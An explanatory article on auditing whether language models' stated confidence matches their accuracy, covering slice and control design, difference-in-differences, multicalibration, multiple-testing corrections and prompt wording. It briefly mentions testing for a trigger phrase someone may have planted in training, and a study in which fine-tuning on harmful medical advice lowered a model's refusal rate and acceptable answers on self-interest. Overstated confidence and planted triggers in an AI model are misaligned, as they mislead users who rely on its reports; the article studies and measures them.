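# Calibration audits of stated confidence in language models: comparing a domain slice with a control set

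## What stated confidence, calibration and a slice comparison are

A calibration audit tests whether a language model's stated confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. The auditor asks the model a set of questions, requests a probability that each answer is correct, grades the answers and compares the probabilities with the grades. If about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 65% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

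Audits often focus on one kind of question rather than the whole model. Someone may suspect that a model overstates its confidence on drug doses, or that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of text) has inflated its confidence on points of law. The auditor assembles a slice, which is the set of questions whose calibration is in doubt, and a control, which is a comparison set that resembles the slice in everything except the property under test. For each set, the auditor computes the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The simplest design compares the two gaps in a single model. To study the effect of changing a model, the auditor measures both gaps before and after, then subtracts the rise in the control's gap from the rise in the slice's. If the gap rises from 4 to 12 points on the slice and from 3 to 6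 on the control, this difference-in-differences is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

### Three signals of confidence

A language model writes its reply in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token confidence is a score that an auditor computes from these probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, it can simply be the probability of the chosen option's letter. For a longer answer, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to make short and long answers comparable.

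Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is the probability the model gives in its reply, as a number or in words, that its answer is right. The model generates this text as it does the rest of the reply, and it need not match the token probabilities.

A third way to get a confidence number is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and take the share of replies that give the same answer. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, count consistency among alternative replies among the main methods for detecting fabricated answers. However, this share measures how stable an answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

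Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They ask evaluators to state which of these signals they are testing.

An auditor who can reach a model only through an API, the interface a company sells access through, usually works with stated confidence. Token confidence requires log-probabilities, which a text-only interface does not return. Even when they are available, the auditor has to decide which tokens carry the answer and how to allow for length, and both choices affect the result. Repeated sampling works through any interface, but taking ten samples per question turns a 400-question audit into 4,000 calls, and free-text answers need a rule for when different wordings count as the same answer. Stated confidence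 needs only one call per question and a line of instructions. Users and downstream programs also read it, so errors in it can affect what they do.

A drawback of stated confidence is that the cause of poor calibration can be unclear. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish whether a model's internal state carries information about its uncertainty from whether its words convey that information accurately. Stated confidence reflects both, and it also depends on how the request is phrased.

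### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated when

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence is not evidence of miscalibration unless we consider it alongside many others at 80%.

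A model that says 70% after every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025), seven of ten pictures show cats. The model answers "cat" with 70% confidence regardless of the picture, and its calibration error is zero.

The 70% model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A model that always gives the same number scores 0.5, the level expected by chance. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of its right answers and 95% to each of its wrong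 ones, and again gets 70% right. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every right answer outranks every wrong one, but its mean confidence is 97.8%, so its overconfidence gap is almost 28 points. An audit of overconfidence cannot rely on AUROC alone, because adding a constant to all of a model's confidences can ruin calibration without changing AUROC.

### Why a pooled figure is not enough

Calibration is an average over the questions the auditor chose, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in the domain slice and 300 in the control set, and states 80% confidence in every answer.

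| Set | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 100 | 80% | 65 | 65% | +15 points |
| Control | 300 | 80% | 255 | 85% | −5 points |
| Pooled | 400 | 80% | 320 | 80% | 0 |

The pooled error is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 15 points on the slice and underconfident by 5 on the control. Finer pooled statistics don't reveal this difference either. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size, where a bin is a group of answers with similar stated confidence. All 400 answers here fall in one bin, so ECE is also zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated confidence and correctness (1 or 0), is 0.16, the same as for a model that states 80% confidence and is 80% accurate on both sets.

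The pooled gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how many questions come from each set. With 200 questions in each set and the same accuracies, pooled accuracy would be 75%, and the same model would look overconfident by 5 points rather than zero.

Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a confidence score that is systematically too low on the capitals of US states and too high on citations to the academic literature for theorems in functional analysis. Such a score could still be perfectly calibrated overall. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) measured a similar case in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, using answers to computer-security questions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Among answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They then split these answers by the model's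 written-out reasoning. Where the reasoning weighed several plausible answers, accuracy was 50.0% at a mean confidence of 75.6%; for the rest, it was 90.6% at 76.4%. The confidence came from a separate predictor that the researchers had already calibrated topic by topic, not from the model's own statements, but the errors cancel in the same way. Errors can also cancel within a slice, since calibration on the topic "computer security" did not prevent a 26-point error on an identifiable part of it.

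Medical imaging has a similar practice for the same reason. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes calibration separately on each held-out portion of the data and then averages the results, because pooling portions with different disease rates would let overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

The formal demand that calibration hold within groups is called multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, it requires

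P(answer is right | confidence = p, answer belongs to group g) = p, for every p and every group g in the collection.

Multi-accuracy is a weaker requirement, met when mean confidence equals accuracy within each group, so that every group's overconfidence gap is zero. The difference matters for an audit because a slice can have a gap of zero and still be miscalibrated, if its answers at 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time and its answers at 60% are right more than 60% of the time.

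Requiring calibration on every possible group is too strict, because one such group is the set of all wrong answers, on which any confidence above zero is too high. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an auditor who arrives after the outcomes are known and finds a group that did better than predicted. The predictor may have failed to capture something about that group, or its members may have been lucky. They therefore require calibration only on groups that someone could have identified from the data available at the time of prediction. In a slice comparison, the slice must therefore be defined by a property visible in the question or the reply, not by the grade.

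### From weather forecasts to language models

The arithmetic of calibration audits is much older than language models. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. The squared error now called the Brier score has that property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier applied it to ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. Saying 30% every time would have matched the frequency of rain and scored 0.42; the actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19, where lower is better. (Brier summed over both outcomes, so these figures are twice what the modern one-outcome version gives.) The paper also sorts 85 forecasts into five probability bands and compares the forecasts in each band with the observed frequency of rain, as a calibration audit does. Brier added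 that a good match is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, since the most useful ones lie near 0 and 1.

Psychologists then applied the comparison to people. In the standard experiment, a person picks one of two answers to a general-knowledge question and gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, used 500 such questions and measured overconfidence as mean probability minus proportion correct, the same signed gap that slice comparisons use. Twelve untrained people averaged 74.1% confidence and 68.4% correct, a gap of +5.7 points. Eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence had a gap of −6.8 points, apparently because they had overcorrected. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had reported in 1977 that overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier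 and eventually turns into underconfidence. This hard-easy effect complicates any comparison between sets of unequal difficulty.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem that is relevant to slices. It concerns a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next. This forecaster must expect the average forecast and the observed frequency to converge, both over the full record and over any infinite selection of days, provided that the decision to include each day is made before its outcome is known. Without that condition the result fails, because a critic could pick only the dry days and make any forecast of rain look too high. Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since real forecasters are seldom so well calibrated. A more modest lesson for auditors is that they should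 choose the slice before grading the answers.

Machine learning researchers took up calibration later. They usually credit expected calibration error (ECE) to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Guo and colleagues, who made ECE their main metric in 2017, compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern one of 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's average confidence and accuracy were nearly equal.

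With language models, confidence could for the first time be part of the answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words (2022)* reports fine-tuning GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write a probability next to its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The stated probabilities remained reasonably calibrated when the type of problem changed, and they were not simply copies of the token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know (2022)* studies token confidence instead. The largest models tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved their calibration further.

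Most models that the public uses have since been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. Several studies had found that this training damages the calibration of token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in such models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated on three question sets, often with about half the ECE. This gave auditors a reason besides convenience to ask models for a number, though that number may still be poorly calibrated, since half of a large error can still be large.

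### Current practice

Developers seldom publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. None included calibration results, though all covered dozens of benchmarks. The GPT-4 technical report was an earlier exception and included results on how training with human feedback affected the model's calibration. The two researchers present their review as illustrative rather than complete and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

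They blame convention more than difficulty. Calibration metrics need a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each question, and an accuracy benchmark already produces the verdict. Open-ended replies are harder to assess because it is unclear what counts as the answer or what makes it right. But much of what developers report comes from multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, which don't have this problem.

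The developer's report does not give these models' ordinary level of overconfidence, so to judge a slice against that level, an auditor also has to measure it on the control set.

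## Choosing the slice, the control and the comparison

Suppose someone suspects that a model is overconfident about drug interactions. To test this, an auditor must first decide which questions count as being about drug interactions and what to compare the model's confidence with. If the standard is accuracy alone, it is enough to measure how far stated confidence exceeds accuracy on those questions. But a model that is overconfident by 12 points on drug interactions may be overconfident by 12 points on everything. People who raise this suspicion usually mean one of three things, each of which needs a different comparison: the model is more overconfident on this topic than on others, a recent change made it worse, or something in the prompt triggers the overconfidence.

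### One model, two sets of questions

In the simplest design, the auditor puts the slice and the control to one model and subtracts one overconfidence gap (G) from the other:

D = G(slice) − G(control)

D estimates how much more overconfident the model is on the slice than on the control set. To attribute the difference to the topic, the auditor has to assume that the two sets would have had the same gap if the topic made no difference. This is a strong assumption, because two sets of questions can differ in many other ways.

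*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports that overconfidence in 11 models varied widely between existing question sets. These sets differed in subject, format and difficulty all at once. One had true-or-false trivia questions, another had five-option logic puzzles, and a third had four-option questions about a reading passage. The paper therefore introduces LifeEval, a set in which every question asks for a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they have already reached. The only other thing that varies is how close the guess must be, which changes the difficulty but not the task. Auditors can borrow this idea by writing the slice and the control from one template instead of using two ready-made benchmarks.

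### Before and after a change

If the suspicion concerns fine-tuning or another change to the model, the auditor measures both sets before and after it and takes the difference-in-differences:

DiD = [G_after(slice) − G_before(slice)] − [G_after(control) − G_before(control)]

Subtracting the change in the control set's gap from the change in the slice's gap estimates how much of the slice's change is specific to the slice. Any difference between the sets that adds the same amount to the gap before and after the intervention cancels out. The auditor has to assume that the two gaps would have changed by the same amount if the intervention had no special effect on the slice. Economists, who use this design to study policies, call this assumption parallel trends. The auditor cannot confirm it from the data, because nobody observes the slice without the special effect.

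The assumption fails when scores on one set have less room to change. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated religious beliefs low before an expert spoke, which left little room for a decline afterwards. Stated confidence is more often limited by the ceiling at 100%. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the odds a model gives to every answer and leaves accuracy unchanged. Confidence of 80% on the slice (odds of 4 to 1) rises to 89%, while confidence of 95% on the control (19 to 1) rises to 97%. The difference-in-differences is about 6.5 points, even though fine-tuning changed the odds by the same factor on both sets.

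On a log-odds scale, the same data would show no difference. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the parallel trends assumption holds under every such rescaling essentially only when treatment is as good as random, when neither group's outcomes would have changed without treatment, or when the population is a mixture of those two situations. Topics are not randomly assigned, and fine-tuning can shift confidence on all of them, so it helps to choose a control whose initial confidence and accuracy are close to the slice's, and to fix the scale in advance.

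*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions, no anticipation and no spillover. No anticipation means that the "before" measurement contains none of the effect. A saved copy of the original model guarantees this, but a hosted model may have changed already. For that reason, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to recorded model versions and dates. No spillover means that the change does not affect the control, apart from any shift common to both sets. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence better in some domains also improved its calibration in others. If the control came from those other domains, this assumption would fail, and subtracting the control's change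 would remove part of the effect.

Even a sound difference-in-differences doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning mattered. For this, the auditor needs a second fine-tuned model that differs only in the suspect ingredient. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained one copy of a model on harmful medical advice and another on correct advice for the same questions. The unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct advice 79% and the copy trained on harmful advice 62%. Comparing only the first and last figures would blame the harmful content for the whole 25-point drop. (With 35 requests, the 8-point drop after correct advice was within the noise.)

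Comparison with a control model can also reveal an effect that comparison with the original model understates. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a different style and measured how often it answered questions that it should have declined for lack of information. The rate rose by 0.82 points on average. It fell by 1.53 points in control models trained on the same prompts with answers in their original style, so the new style itself appears to have raised the rate by more than 2 points.

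All other settings have to stay fixed, since they can change the result. One of Kaplan's models was trained on a set of answers of which three-quarters were harmful. On questions about self-interest, it gave acceptable answers 1 point less often than its reference when it reasoned before answering, and 30 points less often when reasoning was off.

### With and without a cue

When the suspicion is about something in the prompt, the auditor can ask every question twice, once with the cue and once without. The cue might be a remark that the user is a pharmacist, or a trigger phrase that someone may have planted in training. With c for stated confidence and y for correctness (1 or 0), the estimate is the average change within questions:

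Δ = mean over questions of [(c − y) with the cue − (c − y) without it]

Each question is its own control, so differences in topic, age of the facts and exposure in training don't confound the comparison. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) reports these paired changes as its main result because models differ sharply in baseline calibration. Pairing also reduces noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-level differences to compare two models, and the same method suits a before-and-after audit.

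The design assumes that the two versions differ only in the cue. Adding a cue sentence also lengthens the prompt, so the version without it should have a neutral sentence of similar length. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) found that a model adopted a wrong claim in 54.2% of answers when the claim came first and in 31.6% when it came after the model had committed to an answer. The prompts for the two conditions were not matched in length, which Liu concedes may explain part of the difference.

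The cue must also reach the model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), 24% of the pairs for one type of cue were identical after software had prepared the prompts. Finally, the first answer must not influence the second, so each version needs a fresh conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues point out in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) that this is impossible with people, who remember their first judgment.

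This design cannot test the effect of a topic, because removing the drug interaction from a question makes it a different question. It can test whether a cue has a larger effect on one topic than on another, if the auditor applies the cue to both sets and compares the two values of Δ. But that comparison is again a difference-in-differences, with the same ceiling problem.

### Defining the slice by a written rule

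A rule for the slice should let two people who have not seen the model's answers sort the same questions in the same way. "Questions that name two prescription drugs and whose answer depends on taking them together" is a better rule than "questions about drug interactions" because it is more specific, and the auditor can check it by having two pharmacists sort a sample independently. Numerical cutoffs should be set without looking at the model's errors, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) do in *Measurement Under Selection* when they define a "long" question as one with more words than the median.

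If an audit runs a large test and then picks the topic with the worst gap as its slice, that topic will usually look worse than it is. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every answer and is 70% accurate on each of twenty topics, so its true gap is 10 points everywhere. With 50 questions per topic, each measured gap has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points from chance alone, and the largest of the twenty will average about 22 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it in clinical trials, where a confidence interval that ignores the search also misses the true effect too often.

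Searching is still a good way to find ideas, provided that the auditor measures them on new questions. Repantis and colleagues screened 34 properties of questions from a reading benchmark, and one stood out, with a 36-point difference in error rates. The difference was 5 points on held-out questions. Kaplan used a pilot run to choose which traits to study, then wrote new questions for them. The drop for self-interest was 18 points in the pilot and 12 points on the new questions.

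A failure to confirm a pattern on new data can mean there was too little data. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues used confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time.

### What the control should share with the slice

The control set should first match the slice in answer format and number of options. A guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five, so accuracy can differ even when the model knows equally little about both sets. Questions should be of similar length, because a long question may include more clues or more distractions. The facts should also be of similar age, because a model's training data won't include a drug warning issued after they were collected, but will probably include one that has been in textbooks for decades.

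Exposure in training is harder to match. Michael and colleagues expect a model that has seen the relevant tables or answers to be both more accurate and more confident. Outside auditors usually cannot inspect the training data, but they can compare publication dates, avoid pairing a public benchmark with freshly written questions, and choose names that appear about equally often on the web. Difficulty also affects the gap, but matching on it can introduce selection bias.

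Reporting how well the sets match lets readers judge the comparison. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) pairs politically sensitive requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and reports average lengths of 16.1 and 14.0 words for the pools they came from. Even with carefully matched prompts, its main comparison, between four American and four Chinese models, depended on which models were included. The estimated difference-in-differences in refusals was 18.4 points with all eight models and −0.9 without two of the American ones.

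### Near, distant and placebo sets

If the slice covers drug interactions, a near control might consist of questions about the side effects of single drugs, and a distant one of questions about geography. The near control is more comparable to the slice, but it is also more likely to be affected by whatever affects the slice. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a study of levees that dealt with the same problem by comparing the prices of properties the levees protected, properties exposed to their side effects, and unaffected properties.

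Using both controls helps locate an effect. If fine-tuning raises the gap by 12 points on drug interactions, 11 on side effects and 2 on geography, the problem probably affects medicine in general. If the figures are 12, 2 and 2, the problem is narrower. With only the near control, side effects, the first pattern would look like almost no effect.

A placebo slice is a set on which the auditor expects no effect. If an effect appears, something in the method is producing it. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited disease-prediction models on synthetic patients. They used sex as a placebo because they had built in no disparity by sex. The largest difference in error rates between groups averaged 0.034 for sex and 0.509 for insurance status. Repantis and colleagues make placebo slices by shuffling the labels that assign questions to a slice. Kaplan instead had each model answer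 everything twice. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, though the model had not changed.

A placebo comparison needs enough data to detect a problem. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the difference by age averaged 0.113 and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 or more.

### Testing many slices

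If an auditor tests twenty independent slices at the 5% level and none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of flagging at least one. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, therefore argue that finding some disparity among many groups is hardly surprising, and that the useful task is to identify which groups have a serious one.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false flag to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and flags slices until a p-value exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of flags that are false to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r/m, and flags every slice up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest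 of ten p-values are 0.004, 0.013, 0.028 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.10. Holm flags one slice, because 0.013 exceeds the second limit of about 0.0056. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% flags three, because 0.028 is within the third limit of 0.030 and all the larger p-values exceed their limits.

The choice of correction for multiple tests depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Cherian and Candès accept a share of false flags when they search 58 demographic groups for high error rates, but they use a stricter guarantee to certify that a group is safe, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false alarm. The correction has to cover every slice tested, including those the auditor doesn't report. Repantis and colleagues tested 34 properties, and the one that stood out had a p-value of 0.008 before correction and 0.28 after.

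*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an open-ended search for differences between two versions of a model. A language model reads some of the replies from both versions and proposes differences, then statistical tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction check each proposal.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Correcting for the number of tests only works if that number is known. An auditor who tries three prompts, two controls and several ways of handling refusals has run many tests, even if the write-up reports only one. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) fixed the hypotheses, the direction of each test, the smallest effects of interest, how missing answers would be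 handled and which tests each Holm correction would cover.

Good predictions include numbers, which leave little room for reinterpretation. For example, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) registered the prediction that seven small models would state at least 95% confidence on more than 60% of questions on average.

Michael and colleagues' plan had no rule for replies that gave every option zero confidence, or for 54 hedged replies such as "maybe", so they dropped both and disclosed it. They also kept only questions that every model had answered successfully, and cleaning reduced one set from 230 questions to 86. Losing that many questions can change what a slice represents, so the rule for missing answers deserves as much thought as the main test.

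Registration also separates planned tests from later discoveries. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the registered way of training a model to state its confidence failed and that a version devised afterwards worked well, and it labels each accordingly. Liu's registration required a check on tool use, which failed, so Liu presents every result as exploratory. Roy and colleagues saw the largest disparities in combinations of groups, such as race with insurance, but they report these as untested because their plan had not covered tests for them and some cells held only 30 patients.

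Registering a plan is weaker evidence in a language model audit than in a clinical trial, because an auditor can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. The evidence is stronger if the plan was registered before the model's release.

### From a suspicion to question lists

The drug-interaction suspicion involves one model and no recent change, so it calls for the first design. The auditor might restate it by asking whether, on four-option questions, the overconfidence gap is at least 10 points larger for interactions between two drugs than for side effects of one drug. The 10-point threshold is a judgment about what would matter to users, and it helps determine how many questions the audit needs. In this example, each list has 400 questions.

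| List | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | Names two drugs; the answer depends on taking them together | A patient takes warfarin and fluconazole. What is the main risk of the combination? (Bleeding) |
| Near control | Names one drug; asks for a side effect | A patient takes lisinopril. Which of these is a common side effect? (Dry cough) |
| Placebo slice | Names two drugs; the answer depends on only one | A patient takes warfarin and fluconazole. What does fluconazole treat? (Fungal infections) |
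| Distant control | Names two places; no medical content | A traveller visits Vienna and Budapest. Which river flows through both? (The Danube) |

The three medical lists draw on the same 200 common drugs, so familiarity with the names is roughly equal. Every medical answer comes from official prescribing information published at least two years before the model's training cutoff. Items have a similar average length in all four lists, and the right answer appears equally often in each position. The placebo slice tests whether naming two drugs alone raises the gap, even when the question isn't about an interaction.

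The auditor then writes down what would support the suspicion. The slice's gap must exceed the near control's by at least 10 points and must also exceed the placebo slice's, and the 95% interval for each difference must exclude zero. Since both conditions must hold, they need no correction for multiple testing. The distant control shows whether overconfidence extends to medicine as a whole. If the auditor also compares eight classes of drug within the slice, they apply a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to those eight tests.

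Before the main run, two pharmacists check the medical lists against the rules without seeing the model's answers. The auditor registers the lists, the prompt, the model version and its settings. Twenty spare questions, kept out of the final lists, are enough to check that the prompt works.

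## Asking a model for its confidence

With the question lists ready, the auditor has to decide how to ask for a probability. The wording can change the number a model gives, and sometimes the answer too. Here is a complete prompt for one question from the drug-interaction slice:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Reply with two lines and nothing else.

Answer: the letter of one option
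Confidence: a whole number from 0 to 100, the percent chance that this answer is right

Question: A patient takes warfarin and fluconazole. What is the main risk of the combination?
A. Hearing loss
B. Low blood sugar
C. Bleeding
D. Kidney stones
```

The fixed labels let a program read most replies, though some will be unreadable or refusals. The prompt asks for a single guess and, in the same reply, the model's confidence in that guess on a scale of 0 to 100. The auditor sends the prompt once. Researchers have tested alternatives to each of these choices.

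### Two studies from 2023

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the Tian study estimated those probabilities from how often each answer appeared in ten samples, rather than reading them directly.

In the same year, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported less favourable results. They tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on eight question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to professional law. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, well above their accuracy. Average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.63, so its confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

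Xiong and colleagues also tried four other prompts:

- The model reasons step by step before giving its answer and confidence.
- The model sees its answer again in a separate conversation and judges how likely it is to be right.
- The model rates each step of its solution, and the researchers multiply the ratings. Ten steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 60%.
- The model gives several guesses, each with a probability. This prompt came from Tian and colleagues.

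All four methods tended to reduce overconfidence, but none was best for every model and question set. Using a separate conversation helped GPT-4 most consistently, and using several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

Later work has qualified both studies. Stated confidence can now separate correct from incorrect answers much better than it did in 2023. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, although each model made fewer than ten errors and the questions differed from those in the 2023 study. Kim and Kang found that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how researchers measure token confidence.

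### In the same reply or in a second call

Asking for the answer and the confidence together takes one call and resembles a user asking a model how sure it is. But because the request for confidence is in the same prompt as the question, it can change the answer. Kim and Kang gave five models the same questions with two prompts, one asking for a short answer and a probability and the other for only a short answer. The text of the two answers differed for 59.5% of the questions. Many of these differences may be trivial, but a changed answer can also be graded differently.

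With a second call, the auditor first collects the answers, then shows each one to the model and asks for the chance that it is right. This keeps accuracy fixed, so if the auditor tries several wordings of the confidence question, any change in the overconfidence gap comes from the stated confidence. This method takes at least twice as many calls and can give different calibration results for the same model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence*, DeepSeek Flash was 90.9% accurate. Its ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence with the answer and 0.133 in a second call, where its mean confidence fell to 77.6%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the second call also raised ECE, from 0.048 to 0.075, but slightly improved AUROC.

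The auditor also has to decide whether the second call presents the answer in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two placements on six open models with MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They placed each option, right or wrong, once in the model's reply and once in the user's message. They then asked for confidence as a percentage and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", and measured the token probability of "true" when the model judged whether the answer was correct.

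All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 15.8 points for the "true" probability, 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the labels, described in the abstract as up to 26% higher confidence. For individual models, the difference was as large as 46 points. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, had a difference of 11.2 points on the percentage scale. Moving the answer to the user's message also reduced calibration error, so the researchers recommend it as a simple fix that requires no retraining.

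The researchers call this an ownership bias, but they assigned every option to the models, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The experiment varied which side of the conversation the answer appeared on. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Either difference could contribute to the effect.

The effect of the answer's placement varies between question sets, and for a slice comparison this variation matters more than the effect's size. On the percentage scale, the effect averaged 18 points on MMLU, 10 on grade-school mathematics and 8 on questions about common misconceptions. If it varies similarly between slice and control, it could create or hide a difference of several points, even when the auditor uses the same placement for both. An auditor who wants to know what users will see should leave the answer in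 the model's reply, and can run the other placement as a check.

### Before or after reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The auditor can ask for confidence before this reasoning or after it, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the two numbers estimate different things:

confidence before = P(answer is right | question)

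confidence after = P(answer is right | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the right confidence is 60%. Afterwards, confidence should be high for the six successes and low for the four failures, provided that the reasoning reveals whether the attempt succeeded. Averaged over many questions, both kinds of confidence should equal accuracy, so the overconfidence gap means the same thing for both. AUROC means something different for each, because confidence stated in advance cannot separate successful from failed attempts at the same question.

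Finlay and colleagues trained models to give two confidence numbers. The reward depended on how closely the first matched the share of attempts that succeeded and how closely the second matched the grade of the particular answer. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for only one number. A model without this training may not distinguish the two requests as well.

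Reasoning alone does not make a model's stated confidence track difficulty. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 50%, and high confidence was common even on wrong answers. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration. The trained model's success rate fell by 39.1% from one mathematics test to a harder one, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. For such a model, a domain slice that is harder than its control set would therefore show a larger overconfidence gap, whatever the slice's topic.

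Reasoning can also change which of two sets looks worse. Xiong and colleagues report these calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

| Prompt | ECE, school arithmetic | ECE, professional law |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 0.660 | 0.443 |
| Reasoning first | 0.101 | 0.397 |

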